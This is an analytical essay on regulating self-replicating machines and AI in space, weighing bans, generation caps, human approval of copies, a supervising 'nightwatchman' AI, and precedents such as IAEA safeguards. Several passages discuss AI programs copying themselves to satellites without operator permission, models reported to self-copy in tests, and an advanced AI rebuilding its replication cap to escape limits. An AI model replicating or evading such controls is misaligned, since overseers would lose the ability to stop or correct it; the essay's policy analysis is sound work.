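A lunar factory that imports its chips is not strictly a physical replicator, because it cannot make a working copy from raw materials alone, but it could come very close. If a 100-tonne factory contained 100 kg of chips and made everything else itself, its closure would be 99.9%, and one 100-tonne cargo would hold enough chips for 1,000 copies. After that delivery, the factories could multiply for about ten years without another. It seems more useful to call such a factory a partial replicator, and to ask how many copies its stock of chips would allow, than to insist that it does not replicate.

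Ellery's vacuum tubes might remove the need for imports, but they could not run an advanced AI model. A factory that used them could copy itself with only a very simple controller. To copy an advanced AI as well without help, the factory would have to make advanced chips, which are probably the hardest of its parts to produce on the Moon. Until factories can make those chips, an AI on Earth could direct them by radio, but only the factories would be replicating.

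### A program that moves between satellites

To move a program from one satellite to another, the first computer sends a copy and then deletes its own. If the deletion fails, two copies are left running instead of one. A backup that no computer is running would not count as a replica under the definition used here, although it could become one within seconds.

The number of copies is by itself a poor guide to whether an AI is self-replicating. SpaceX expects to control where computing work runs across Earth and space, and to shift work away from satellites that fail. Its scheduling software might start the same AI model on thousands of satellites in a day, but this would not be self-replication, because the operator would be doing the copying. The model would be self-replicating if it copied itself to another satellite without the operator's permission and kept running on both.

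An AI that runs the scheduling software itself is harder to classify. Suppose the operator tells it to keep the service going, and it responds to a rise in demand by starting another copy of itself on a spare satellite. The AI has replicated with the operator's general authorisation, but without approval for that particular copy. From the outside, this would look the same as an AI spreading for reasons of its own. To tell the two apart, an investigator would need to know what limits the operator had set and whether the AI had kept to them.

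## The case for and against banning self-replication in space

A ban on self-replication in space would forbid a technology before anyone has built it. Its supporters therefore have to show that waiting for evidence of harm would be too risky. They can draw on four claims, most of which appear in Forethought's work on interstellar probes:

1. Machines that copy themselves can multiply faster than people can bring them under control.
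2. Each copy inherits its parent's errors, including any change in its goals.
3. Over long distances, nobody can correct a mistake in time.
4. Whoever expands first can take resources that others will never recover.

If all four claims are true, a mistake in the first machine could be permanent, and the safest course is not to build it. But they are much more convincing for probes sent to other stars than for factories on the Moon.

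### Growth and control

The best-known version of the fear is "grey goo". In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler imagined microscopic replicators that escaped from a laboratory, spread like pollen and reduced the living world to dust within days. He thought this unlikely and later wished he had never used the phrase. According to Universe Today, Ellery also doubts it, because available resources would limit how far the machines could spread.

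Ellery's reply doesn't settle much, since the Moon has room for billions of factories. The slow pace of replication is a better reason to expect people to keep control there. If each factory copied itself once a year, as NASA's team assumed, one factory left unchecked for five years would become 32. While the factories still needed chips from Earth, their supplier could also stop the growth by withholding them. People would have plenty of time to act, though they might still fail to, most likely because someone was profiting from the factories.

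An AI program can copy itself far faster than a factory can, so it could more easily outpace its overseers. In orbit, however, each copy would need a computer. The program could take over existing satellites, but it could not add more unless somebody launched them.

### Inherited errors

Engineers can greatly reduce the risk from random copying errors. Suppose each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of an error that changes how the machine behaves. Among a million copies, there is a 63% chance of at least one such error. Then suppose every factory compares the new machine's program with a stored fingerprint before switching it on, and this check misses one error in a million. The chance of even one faulty machine among the million falls to about one in a million.

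Perfect copying would reproduce any flaw in the original design. It also would not prevent goals from changing later, as an AI learns or as colonists alter their machines. Forethought expects distant settlements to drift from their founders' values. It considers it statistically inevitable that some will go badly wrong across billions of galaxies, each with millions of star systems.

This inference holds for harms that any colony could commit, such as creating suffering on an enormous scale. It is weaker for disasters that may be physically impossible, because if they are, the number of reckless colonies makes no difference. An example is vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy all matter in its path. Forethought cites Damon Binder's estimate of about a 25% chance that anyone could ever trigger it deliberately.

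The values of human settlers with ordinary tools would also drift over thousands of years, just as those of replicating machines would. Anyone who finds the argument from drift decisive should probably want limits on interstellar settlement in general, including a ban on replicators.

### Distance

A radio signal takes 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon, at most about 22 minutes to reach Mars and about four hours to reach Neptune. It takes more than four years to reach the nearest star beyond the Sun and 2.5 million years to reach the Andromeda galaxy. Kevin Kohler, whom Forethought cites, points out that empires have held together with delays of up to about three months, the time a ship once took to sail from England to Australia. By that standard, a government on Earth could give orders to machines anywhere among the planets.

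Distance is a poor reason to ban replication on the Moon. Mars is a harder case because a repair crew would take more than half a year to get there, although new instructions would arrive within minutes.

Outside the solar system, the claim is very difficult to answer. An order to stop would take four years to reach even the nearest star, while the machines there kept multiplying, and a faulty machine might ignore it. Sending an enforcer later might also fail, since Forethought warns that a rogue colony could outrun or overpower it. The best reply is that a probe could carry its own safeguards from the start. That would be a reason to regulate probes strictly rather than ban them, if someone could build safeguards good enough to trust for millions of years.

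### The advantage of going first

According to *how to make the future better*, a single country or company that seized unowned resources in the solar system could turn a temporary technological lead into permanent superiority. The essay's figure of a billionfold increase in energy is reasonable, since the Sun emits about two billion times the energy that reaches the Earth.

A ban could make this worse by rewarding whoever broke it. Suppose two countries agree not to build replicating factories on the Moon, but one cheats and its factories double in number every year. If the other takes five years to discover this and finish its own first factory, the cheat will already have 32. If both then double at the same rate, the ratio will stay at 32 to one for as long as the doubling lasts. With a delay of only one year, the ratio would be two to one.

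The same arithmetic supports having some rule, because without one every country would have a reason to start before the others. Forethought fears such a race between the stars, in which settlers waste resources by accelerating ever more probes towards the speed of light, though it admits that nobody knows how large the waste would be. But a rule can prevent a race only if each side expects to discover cheating early, so a ban that nobody could monitor might be worse than none.

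A country could also seize resources without self-replicating machines, by using enough ordinary rockets to occupy the Moon's few icy craters. If the worry is unfair shares, a rule about who may take what would address it more directly than a ban on self-replication.

### What a ban would cost

Ellery wants replicating machines to build the infrastructure for a lasting human presence on the Moon. They would use common minerals, which he prefers to mining scarce lunar water for rocket fuel. He told Universe Today that the Moon and asteroids are "just hunks of rock" and that he sees nothing wrong with using them. He also imagines replicating probes scouting other star systems before people set out.

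Tuccille's *In Space, Regulators Seek To Boldly Go Where No Bureaucrat Has Gone* (2026) opposes intrusive lunar regulation in general. He argues that mining would disrupt nothing because the Moon is a dead place where nobody currently does anything, and he fears that red tape will stifle new companies. He is right that a lunar factory cannot damage an ecosystem, but he dismisses astronomers too quickly, since they do have research there that large-scale mining could spoil.

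Tuccille's own main example suggests that a ban on self-replication would cost today's space companies very little. Interlune, a start-up, and the manufacturer Vermeer have built a full-scale prototype of an excavator to process 100 tonnes of lunar soil an hour for the rare gas helium-3. The ban wouldn't affect this excavator, because it is an ordinary machine made on Earth. The cost would come later, when somebody wanted more machinery on the Moon than they could afford to ship there. It could then be very large, because replication is attractive where shipping is the main expense.

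### Six kinds of limit

A total ban on replication in space has no prominent advocate. People who worry about AI or industry in space have mostly proposed narrower limits. *Don't turn the moon into the Wild West, scientists warn* (Pultarova, 2026) reports that Florian Rabitz of Kaunas University of Technology and Xiao-Shan Yap of Utrecht University want a pause in lunar industry. *Artificial Intelligence and International Space Law* (Koskina, 2026) proposes prohibiting harmful results of AI in space rather than regulating the technology itself. The table matches each kind of limit with the nearest proposal.

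| Limit | Nearest proposal | Does it address replication? | Does it mention space? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total ban | None of note | – | – |
| Delay until states agree on rules | Rabitz and Yap's lunar moratorium | Only as one kind of industry | Yes |
| Cap on generations | Ellery's shrinking memory | Yes, physical | Yes |
| Human approval for each copy | *Global Call for AI Red Lines* | Yes, software, as an example | No |
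| Ban on harmful results | Koskina's treaty | Not among its examples | Yes |
| Supervising AI on every probe | AI 2040's space supplement and Forethought | Yes, through control of onward probes | Yes |

A total ban would be hard to define, even though it sounds like the clearest of the six. If it covered only machines that make all their own parts, a company could import chips and legally keep multiplying its factories for years. A looser definition might cover any group of machines that makes most of its own parts, but that would include an ordinary lunar industry that had become good at repairing itself.

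### A delay

Rabitz and Yap propose a temporary international ban on all industrial activity on the Moon, with an exception for well-justified scientific missions. They fear irreversible damage to the lunar environment, to future research and to the Moon's cultural value. Rabitz also expects whoever first builds large infrastructure there to start marking out exclusive zones. The pause would give governments time to agree on safety, environmental assessments and how to share the benefits, according to KTU (2026).

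Rabitz and Yap cite the ban on commercial mining in Antarctica as their precedent. States agreed to that ban in 1991, before any company had started mining there, and nobody is mining the Moon yet either. But the United States and China both plan lunar bases, and private companies have raised money for lunar industry, so a pause would meet more resistance than the Antarctic ban did.

As a limit on replication, the moratorium covers too much and too little. It would stop Interlune's excavator, which cannot copy itself. It might allow a small replicating factory if its builders presented it as an experiment, since testing such a machine has an obvious scientific purpose. It would not apply to asteroids, where a replicator could find many of the same materials.

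A delay matters more for nearby projects than for distant ones. At the 10% yearly discount rate that Ellery uses, putting off a lunar project by ten years cuts its present value by about 61%. For a probe to Andromeda, a century's wait would add at most 0.004% to a journey of at least 2.5 million years. Forethought would accept a delay for interstellar probes to give people time to reflect on the rules and learn more about the dangers. This seems right, because so little is lost by waiting and nobody can call a fast probe back.

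*How to make the future better (other than by reducing extinction risk)* recommends that major new institutions should expire unless their members reauthorise them. It gives the example of Intelsat, the satellite organisation, which began under interim agreements. Negotiations on permanent agreements opened after five years, and the permanent agreements came into force four years later. Countries other than the United States were readier to join because the first terms were temporary. A lunar moratorium on self-replication with a fixed end date might attract reluctant governments in the same way, but a company could wait for it to expire.

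A reader of Forethought's proposal suggested expanding in stages. People would increase their resources tenfold, see what went wrong, and only then increase them tenfold again. The reader counted about seven more steps before people used their full share of the Sun's output. By then they would have a much better idea of what to guard against before anyone left for another star. A major advantage of this approach over a simple pause is that it produces evidence.

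### A cap on generations

Ellery's cap on replication is modelled on cell division. Human cells can divide only about 40 to 60 times, partly because telomeres, the protective ends of their chromosomes, get shorter with each division. His machines would store their building instructions in a row of magnetic memory cells, with blank cells at the front. The copier sits on the first cell and starts copying from the second, so each new machine has one memory cell fewer than its parent. Once the blank cells run out, the next copy loses part of the instructions.

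Suppose the first machine has a tail of ten cells and every machine makes two copies. The tenth generation still has complete instructions, but its offspring do not, so the total number of working machines is 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 1,024 = 2,047. If every machine makes ten copies, the same tail allows more than 11 billion. The tail limits the number of generations, but copying doesn't seem to shorten the parent's own tail. Capping the number of machines would therefore also require a limit on how many copies each one may make.

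The tail would also have to be far shorter than the biological limit, because if each machine made two copies, the fortieth generation alone would contain about 1.1 trillion machines, several times the number of stars in the Milky Way.

Copying errors are another difficulty, because the machines must copy the cap along with everything else. If a faulty copier started from the first cell, its descendants would never lose their tails. Most cancer cells escape their limit similarly, by rebuilding their telomeres. If each copy had a one-in-a-million chance of this fault, a population of 2,047 machines would have about a 0.2% chance of producing one, while a population of 11 billion would produce about 11,000.

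Ellery's cap would probably work quite well for a simple machine that copies its instructions blindly, if its designers kept the numbers small. But an advanced AI that understood its own design could build a longer tail, as could a human owner who wanted more factories. Ellery presents the cap partly as a way to show a nervous public that engineers are working on the problem. It is a good start for that purpose, but it offers little protection against anyone who wants to get round it.

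### Human approval and the Red Lines call

Having humans approve every copy would take less work than it sounds, at least at first. If a lunar factory and its descendants each made one copy of themselves a year, they would need approval for 524,288 copies in the twentieth year. About 260 full-time reviewers could spend an hour on each. But they would review the same design thousands of times, and would probably start approving requests out of habit.

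A regulator could approve batches instead. While factories still need imported chips, each delivery could serve as the licence, since it would hold only enough chips for a set number of copies. This would fail once the factories could make their own chips. It could not work at all for interstellar probes, because a probe at the nearest star would wait more than eight years for an answer.

In *Safely advancing a spacefaring humanity with artificial intelligence*, Richards, Cernev and colleagues (2023) distinguish four levels of human involvement in supervising AI in space, from full command to none. They would give a system more freedom as it proved reliable, and bring people back in when it faced a new kind of decision. For potentially lethal uses, such as life support and weapons, they want a hard limit that always keeps people substantially involved. They do not discuss self-replication,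 but a decision to build another factory could reasonably count as new the first few times and as routine later.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* is the most prominent text that would require approval. Its example covers AI systems "capable of replicating" without human authorisation, whether or not they have done so. Researchers reported in May 2026 that existing models could copy themselves in tests, so on a literal reading some developers have already crossed this red line. If the rule applied only to systems that had copied themselves without permission, those models would be lawful until one did so. Negotiators would have to choose between these versions, and companies would accept the second far more easily.

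The campaign does not endorse this or any other red line, and leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats. Participants in its workshops repeatedly raised the same six areas of risk, including loss of control, cyberattacks and autonomous weapons. Self-replication is not one of the six, though it would presumably come under loss of control.

Signatories asked governments to reach an agreement, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The organisers themselves hoped only that the UN Dialogue in July would produce a list of clear red lines, and that by the end of the year either a General Assembly resolution would invite negotiations or a group of willing states would start them. Even complete success would have meant only starting talks on a treaty. But the Dialogue's co-chairs did not include red lines among the four areas of agreement they identified, and in early December a finished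 agreement by the deadline was unrealistic.

### Banning results

Koskina thinks states will argue forever about how to define AI or a space weapon, and that they could avoid this by agreeing on what must not happen. A treaty would restate the peaceful purposes of space law and include an annex of prohibited results, such as creating debris, lethal jamming of signals and operating uncontrolled AI systems in orbit. A state that broke a prohibition would automatically be responsible, whatever it had intended, and governments would not need to reveal secret AI research.

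This could work well for debris, which other countries can track. It suits replication less well, because a penalty would be of little use once there was a population of machines that nobody could stop. The phrase "uncontrolled AI systems" also revives the argument about definitions, because somebody would have to decide whether an AI that copies itself under its operator's general instructions is under control.

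Koskina's precedents also support restricting technologies, not just their results. Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty forbids states to put nuclear weapons in orbit, whether or not anyone fires them. The Montreal Protocol protects the ozone layer by controlling a list of named chemicals. Both restrict something because it could cause harm. Koskina partly accepts this approach, since the proposed treaty would also ban specific technologies that enable the prohibited results. An annex naming self-replicating factories would be a sensible use of the model, but it would still be a ban on a technology.

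### A supervisor on every probe

Forethought's nightwatchman takes its name from the philosopher Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", which protects people's rights and does little else. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* had already put a superintelligence of this kind at the centre of a treaty between the United States and China, to avert an all-out race to build one. Forethought published its interstellar version in August 2026. It would work as follows:

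1. People decide on the nightwatchman's design and rules before the first dangerous probe leaves, even if this delays the launch.
2. Every probe that leaves the solar system carries a nightwatchman. Very slow probes, and those that cannot replicate, could be exempt because they pose no threat.
3. At the destination, the nightwatchman makes sure that it stays more powerful than anyone in the colony. It watches the growth of industry and the creation of any new superintelligence.
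4. It stops outgoing probes that lack a copy of itself or that break rules against racing for resources.
5. It checks how colonists use computers and other resources, and prevents a short list of extreme harms, such as destroying the universe or creating suffering on an astronomical scale.
6. It accepts changes to its rules from a legitimate authority, such as a vote of everyone.

Colonists could also ask it to enforce contracts with other star systems, and it might collect taxes for public goods. They would govern themselves in everything else.

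The nightwatchman would copy itself to every settled star, making it the largest self-replicating AI system anyone has proposed. Nobody on Earth could approve each copy, so it would conflict with a strict version of the red line on replication. Its safety would depend on people having made the right decision once, at the start.

Forethought itself raises the objection that whoever set the rules would be locking them in, possibly for good. Rules that were too broad or too hard to change could prevent moral progress, while rules that were too narrow or too easy to change would let colonists get around them. Forethought replies that the nightwatchman may involve close to the least lock-in that can prevent catastrophe, since some alternatives would give an AI all the important decisions. This reply is fair when the nightwatchman is compared with those alternatives, but less persuasive when it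 is compared with a long delay, which would keep every option open.

Voting would do little to loosen the rules. A proposal from Earth would take 2.5 million years to reach Andromeda, and the votes would take as long to return. As the universe expands, messages would eventually stop reaching the most distant settlements. Forethought does not expect updates to be necessary, because people will probably have learned which disasters are possible before they leave the solar system. That might be true for physics, but people's moral views will probably keep changing.

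Another objection is that all the nightwatchmen could share one flaw. Designers could vary them, but each added design raises the chance that at least one is faulty. Suppose each design has an independent 1% chance of a fatal flaw. With a single design, every colony has a 1% chance of losing its protection at once. With ten designs, the chance that all fail is negligible, but the chance that at least one fails is 9.6%. Variety therefore makes sense for harms that stay in one region, such as a local tyranny. For vacuum decay, where one failure would destroy everyone within reach, a single well-tested design would be safer.

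This requires extremely high reliability, because Forethought wants the expected number of failures, across all colonies and all of the future, to be well below one. A billion galaxies with a million settled systems each would make a quadrillion colonies, so each nightwatchman would need less than a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of ever failing. Forethought acknowledges that nobody can build perfectly reliable systems today, but hopes that backups, error correction and mathematically verified software will make the necessary reliability possible.

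The remaining worry is surveillance. A nightwatchman might have to monitor every large industrial site in its star system, which some people would regard as incompatible with freedom or privacy. Forethought would not trust any present government with such power, because a system for finding terrorists can also be used to find dissidents. It suggests that the nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once galaxies have drifted too far apart to affect one another, although this would leave later suffering unchecked. Forethought would probably oppose its own proposal if engineers could not guarantee that a nightwatchman would enforce only its narrow code. Nobody can guarantee that yet, so for now the argument weighs against launching fast-replicating probes.

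### AI 2040's rules for dividing space

The space supplement to AI 2040 mentions a nightwatchman only in passing, as one way to protect property. It is mainly about who should own the resources beyond Earth. The supplement and the scenario's epilogue would give people claims on distant galaxies and let them trade those claims, perhaps after a waiting period. They also discuss handing out only a tenth of the resources at first, another tenth after a century and another after a millennium. A colony could build as many probes as it liked, provided the probes did not seize anyone else's property.

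This directly addresses the fear that the first to expand will take everything, but it may only change who wins. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* objects that people who are rich when advanced AI arrives would buy up everyone else's galaxies and keep them forever. It compares the plan to Russia's privatisation in the 1990s, when ordinary people received shares in state companies and sold them cheaply, and a few owners took control. It proposes either forbidding people to sell their share of space or leaving most of space for later generations to allocate.

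A reader of *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* pointed out that if later rounds gave each person a share, people could claim more by copying themselves. The post's author suggested treating all copies as one person. That might work for identical copies made the day before, but copies that had lived apart for a thousand years would have a good case for being separate people.

*Carving up the future* argues that it is much too soon to write rules for the long-term future, but calls for people to start discussing them publicly in case governments make lasting deals anyway. The AI Futures Project was cautious for a different reason. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of its scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the team kept the space material out of the main text because it feared that talk of auctioning galaxies would put off policymakers in Washington.

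## How the proposals compare with existing international bodies

Governments have overseen nuclear material, Antarctica, the deep seabed and space for decades, though they have never had to divide up galaxies. Since 2025 the UN has also had two bodies for AI. The table shows which of the five oversight jobs each arrangement does, who decides, and what happens when someone breaks the rules.

| Body | Jobs it does | Who decides | Can it inspect? | What follows a breach | Budget or staff |
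|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Monitoring, verifying, keeping records | A board of 35 states, mostly by simple majority | Yes | The board can report the state to the UN Security Council | Over €400 million a year; about 2,500 staff |
| UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, with its lunar team | Drafting rules; its secretariat keeps the register of space objects | More than 100 states, by consensus | No | Nothing automatic | A small UN office in Vienna does the staff work |
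| International Seabed Authority | Setting rules, licensing, some monitoring | A council of 36 states, by consensus or a qualified majority | In law, yes; in practice it relies mostly on contractors' reports | It can fine a contractor or end its contract | Roughly $10–15 million a year; about 50 staff |
| Antarctic Treaty | Setting rules; members verify | 29 states, by consensus | Any of the 29 can inspect any station | Diplomatic pressure; national courts | About ten staff in Buenos Aires |
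| UN scientific panel on AI | Gathering evidence | 40 experts | No | Nothing | UN staff and voluntary donations |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Discussion only | Nobody votes; two co-chairs write a summary | No | Nothing | UN staff and voluntary donations |

None of the six bodies can force a government to do anything. They also keep nothing like a lunar archive, so the Svalbard seed vault remains the better comparison for the lunar vault proposal.

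Much of the difference between these bodies comes from their voting rules. Where every member has to agree, one government can block a new rule, and it usually blocks the rules that would burden it most. The IAEA's board can outvote even a great power, which is one reason people who design AI institutions often use the agency as a starting point.

### How nuclear safeguards work

Madden, in *Viewpoint*, describes safeguards as technical measures for checking that nobody diverts nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 obliges all its members to accept them on all their nuclear material, except the five it recognises as nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France). The process has five steps:

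1. The state declares its nuclear material, gives the agency the designs of its facilities, and reports later changes to its stock.
2. Inspectors compare the buildings with the designs and the stock with the accounts. They weigh items, take samples, and leave cameras and seals that show whether anyone has moved material between visits.
3. Analysts combine the results with other evidence, such as satellite images, and the agency draws a yearly conclusion about the state. If the state has also signed an Additional Protocol, inspectors can visit places it has not declared as nuclear sites, at short notice.
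4. If the state blocks inspectors or cannot account for its material, the agency's director general tells the board. The board can find the state in non-compliance and report it to the Security Council.
5. The Security Council can demand compliance and impose sanctions, unless one of its five permanent members uses its veto. They are the same five countries that the treaty recognises as nuclear powers.

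In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 sites.

All of this works because people can weigh uranium and plutonium. The agency treats highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope used in bombs, as roughly enough for one weapon. In June 2025 Iran held an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, which contains about 265 kg of uranium-235. This matches the agency's estimate that Iran could make up to ten weapons from it after further enrichment.

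AI has no equivalent of the 25 kg threshold used in nuclear safeguards. Inspectors could count chips, but nobody knows how much computing it takes to make a dangerous model, and the amount falls as training methods improve. Theft is also harder to notice than with uranium, because copying a model leaves the original in place and creates no shortfall in the accounts.

### Where safeguards have failed

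Iraq hid a nuclear weapons programme from the International Atomic Energy Agency in the 1980s, some of it at a complex outside Baghdad that inspectors regularly visited. The inspectors checked the material that Iraq declared and had little authority to look anywhere else. The agency discovered the extent of the programme only after the Gulf War of 1991, and governments then created the Additional Protocol to give inspectors broader access.

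North Korea is a more discouraging case because the inspectors did their job. In 1992 their samples suggested that the country had produced more plutonium than it had declared. It refused a special inspection, and in 1993 the board reported it to the Security Council, which asked North Korea to comply but imposed no sanctions. The country expelled the inspectors in 2002, announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

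War has stopped the IAEA's inspections in Iran. On 12 June 2025 Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June. Israel attacked Iran that day, and according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) the IAEA still does not know exactly where the plant is. The IAEA (2025) later asked Iran for new design information for the damaged sites and a special report on its enriched uranium, and said that Iran had no right to suspend its safeguards agreement.

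The formal procedure was then nearly completed. In November 2025 the IAEA board voted 19 to 3, with 12 abstentions, to call for full access in Iran. Qazinform's *IAEA urges wider access in Iran as Tehran rejects new resolution* reports that Russia, China and Niger voted against. Britain, France and Germany had already triggered the return of earlier UN sanctions. In September 2026 the board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

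Even so, the bombed sites stayed closed to inspectors. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026) reports that on 15 November 2026 Iran's deputy foreign minister ruled out access until Iran's conditions were met and the war that began in February was definitively over. He also suspected that the IAEA's request was meant to show how well American weapons had worked. Whether or not he was right, an inspection report on a damaged site would interest whoever had bombed it. A government asked to open its main AI data centres would similarly worry about showing rivals where they are and how it protects them.

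The agency's inability to verify Iran's uranium does not show that Iran has diverted it. Libnanews rightly treats this inability as a failure of control, not as evidence of a breach. Some monitoring has also continued. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, told the Security Council in October that since June 2025 it had identified no work to repair or rebuild the damaged plants. But the agency cannot determine what has happened to the 440.9 kg of uranium by watching buildings from outside.

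The International Atomic Energy Agency works much better when a government cooperates. South Africa dismantled six nuclear bombs before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, and inspectors then spent about two years checking its records and nuclear material to confirm that it had declared everything.

### What GAIA takes from the agency

One Project wants GAIA to have the IAEA's technical expertise, its independence from any single government and its place in the international system, but without letting one powerful nation block action. The IAEA's board offers a model for this, since Russia and China could not block it in November 2025. However, the board's last step is to refer a case to the Security Council, where a permanent member can veto action.

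GAIA would avoid the veto by relying on existing governments to enforce its decisions through regulation, taxes, lawsuits and their control of chips. But the design omits everything that comes before enforcement in the nuclear system. One Project mentions no duty to declare large training runs, no inspectors to check the declarations and no procedure for turning a suspicion into a formal finding. If a company secretly trained a model that the assembly had forbidden, GAIA might learn of it only from a whistleblower or a newspaper. Adding these steps would be compatible with the rest of the plan, but it would make GAIA a much bigger organisation.

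A more serious difficulty is that the International Atomic Energy Agency's compulsory safeguards apply to countries that promised never to build nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers accept inspection only at civilian sites they choose. The United States and China have about 75% and 15% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, according to the preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026). An AI agency that copied the nuclear arrangement would exempt the two most important countries, the United States and China, from the compulsory inspections that most other countries would face.

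One Project argues that GAIA could work without China, comparing GAIA to the IAEA, which did not need the Soviet Union to agree on every point. But the Soviet Union was a founding member of the IAEA, and safeguards became almost universal only after it and the United States had drafted the Non-Proliferation Treaty together. This history supports One Project's case for starting with a few willing states better than its suggestion that a rival power can stay out permanently.

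GAIA would go further than the IAEA by holding stakes in AI companies. The IAEA promotes and polices nuclear power but does not own reactors.

In *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes*, Bayer thinks the comparison with the IAEA is only partly valid, because AI development is more dispersed and moves faster than nuclear technology. She also draws comparisons with the World Trade Organization and two technical bodies that help run the internet and set engineering standards. She finds that organisations that adapt quickly tend to lack the power to coerce, while those that can enforce rules tend to become politicised and slow.

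Bayer proposes a body whose only task is to prevent catastrophes. It would license application programming interfaces (APIs), the connections through which outside software uses an AI model over the internet. A developer that broke the rules would lose its licence without a Security Council vote. This is a simple way to avoid the veto, and probably a quick one. As Bayer acknowledges, however, licensing would miss systems that run in a closed loop, and a developer may keep its most capable model for its own use.

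### Why the Baruch Plan failed

The IAEA was a substitute for a far more ambitious American plan, which the financier Bernard Baruch presented to the UN on 14 June 1946. The plan called for an international authority that would own or control every dangerous stage of atomic energy, beginning with the uranium mines. The authority would inspect freely, and no state could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only after these controls were working.

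Five days later the Soviet Union proposed the opposite order, in which states would ban and destroy nuclear weapons first and work out controls afterwards. *Towards an open transnational constitutional convention for AI and digital communications* (2023) likens calls for AI regulation by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, to Baruch's plan, and describes the Soviet counter-proposal as even more ambitious. The counter-proposal was more ambitious on disarmament, but it offered much less on inspection.

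Neither side could accept the order of steps the other proposed. The American plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory to inspectors and stop work on its own bomb while the United States still had a monopoly. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have destroyed its weapons without knowing whether anyone else was building them. The Soviet Union also refused to give up its veto because it expected to lose votes in an authority where most members were friendly to the United States.

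The UN's atomic energy commission approved the Baruch Plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Guerreschi, who named his coalition after the plan, blames the veto for its failure, but what the plan lacked was the consent of the Soviet Union, the only other country close to building a bomb, which tested its first in August 1949. Majority voting would have produced a charter, but the Soviet Union probably would not have signed it. Like the Baruch Plan, draft treaties to ban superintelligence require somebody to stop first or trust inspectors who have not started work.

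Some designers therefore begin with what the leading power might accept. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sketches a joint project modelled on Intelsat, in which votes depend on investment. The United States would hold 52%, eight other founding members 15% between them, and all countries that agreed to stop training frontier models 10%. The project would sell the remaining 23% in stages. The United States could pass ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the support of six of the nine founders, so the United States could block them but not pass them alone.

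This might well be easier to set up than a UN-led project, and Forethought notes that it would be less exposed to stalemate in the Security Council, but it also concedes that the project would be unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population. China could buy shares, but it would be joining a project that its main rival controlled, which is close to the offer the Soviet Union refused in 1946.

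### The Seabed Authority and the state that stayed outside

The International Seabed Authority is the closest existing body to a working government for a global commons. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea declares minerals in the seabed beyond any country's jurisdiction to be the common heritage of mankind. Anyone who wants to explore or mine there under the convention needs a contract with the Authority and a member state as sponsor. The Authority has about 170 members, not including the United States.

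The other members tried to change that in 1994 by rewriting the mining rules to meet American and other Western objections. They dropped compulsory technology transfer and limits on production, and guaranteed the United States a seat on the council if it joined. President Clinton's administration signed the new agreement, but the Senate has never approved the convention. Countries that weaken an AI charter to attract a great power run the same risk, because the concessions would remain even if that power never joined.

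The United States had passed its own seabed mining law in 1980. On 24 April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits under it for areas beyond national jurisdiction. Five days later the American subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied to mine in the Pacific. The company had spent more than a decade exploring there under contracts with the Authority that Nauru and Tonga sponsored. The Authority's secretary-general objected that no state may authorise such mining alone, and in July 2025 the council ordered an inquiry into whether contractors were meeting their obligations. In January 2026 the United States changed its rules to let companies apply for exploration and mining rights together, and the firm promptly filed a new application for a larger area.

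The Authority can end a contract with one of the company's subsidiaries, but it cannot cancel an American permit. Its members have more influence because the convention forbids them to recognise rights to minerals taken outside its rules. The company's plans depend on an offshore contractor based in Switzerland and a smelter in Japan, both member states. If those governments enforced the convention strictly, the company would need new partners. Strict enforcement depends on their willingness to antagonise the United States, and GAIA would depend in the same way on the states that control the chip supply.

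The Authority had also made it easier for others to bypass it. Its members began drafting rules for commercial mining in 2014 and had still not agreed on them when Trump signed his order, partly because many of them want a moratorium for environmental reasons. But a company that had been waiting for a licence could argue that the international process was not producing results. An AI body that took ten years to agree on its first rules would give developers the same excuse, and they would be far more justified in using it.

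The seabed is in one way an easier test of international oversight than AI, because the mining companies outside the system are still trying to start and the minerals will still be there in 20 years. The United States already has most of the leading AI companies, so an assembly that it ignored would begin in a weaker position than the International Seabed Authority is in now.

### Antarctica, the Moon and open stations

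The Antarctic Treaty is a more encouraging precedent for cooperation between rivals. Twelve states, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed it in 1959, during the Cold War. It bans military activity and freezes the territorial claims of seven countries without requiring any of them to give up a claim. Each voting member may send observers to any station at any time, without needing the host's consent or an international inspectorate.

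Inspections under the Antarctic Treaty cost little and treat strong and weak states alike, since the United States has to open its stations to New Zealand just as New Zealand opens its own. The stakes were also low when the treaty was signed in 1959, because no government was making money from Antarctica or thought its survival depended on a base there. Consensus has become harder to reach since. In 2022, for example, China blocked special protection for emperor penguins, which nearly all the other parties supported.

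A rule against unapproved self-replication on the Moon could adopt the inspection right. Visiting observers could count factories to see whether a new one had appeared, which is most of what they would need to know about physical replication, but they would learn much less about software replication.

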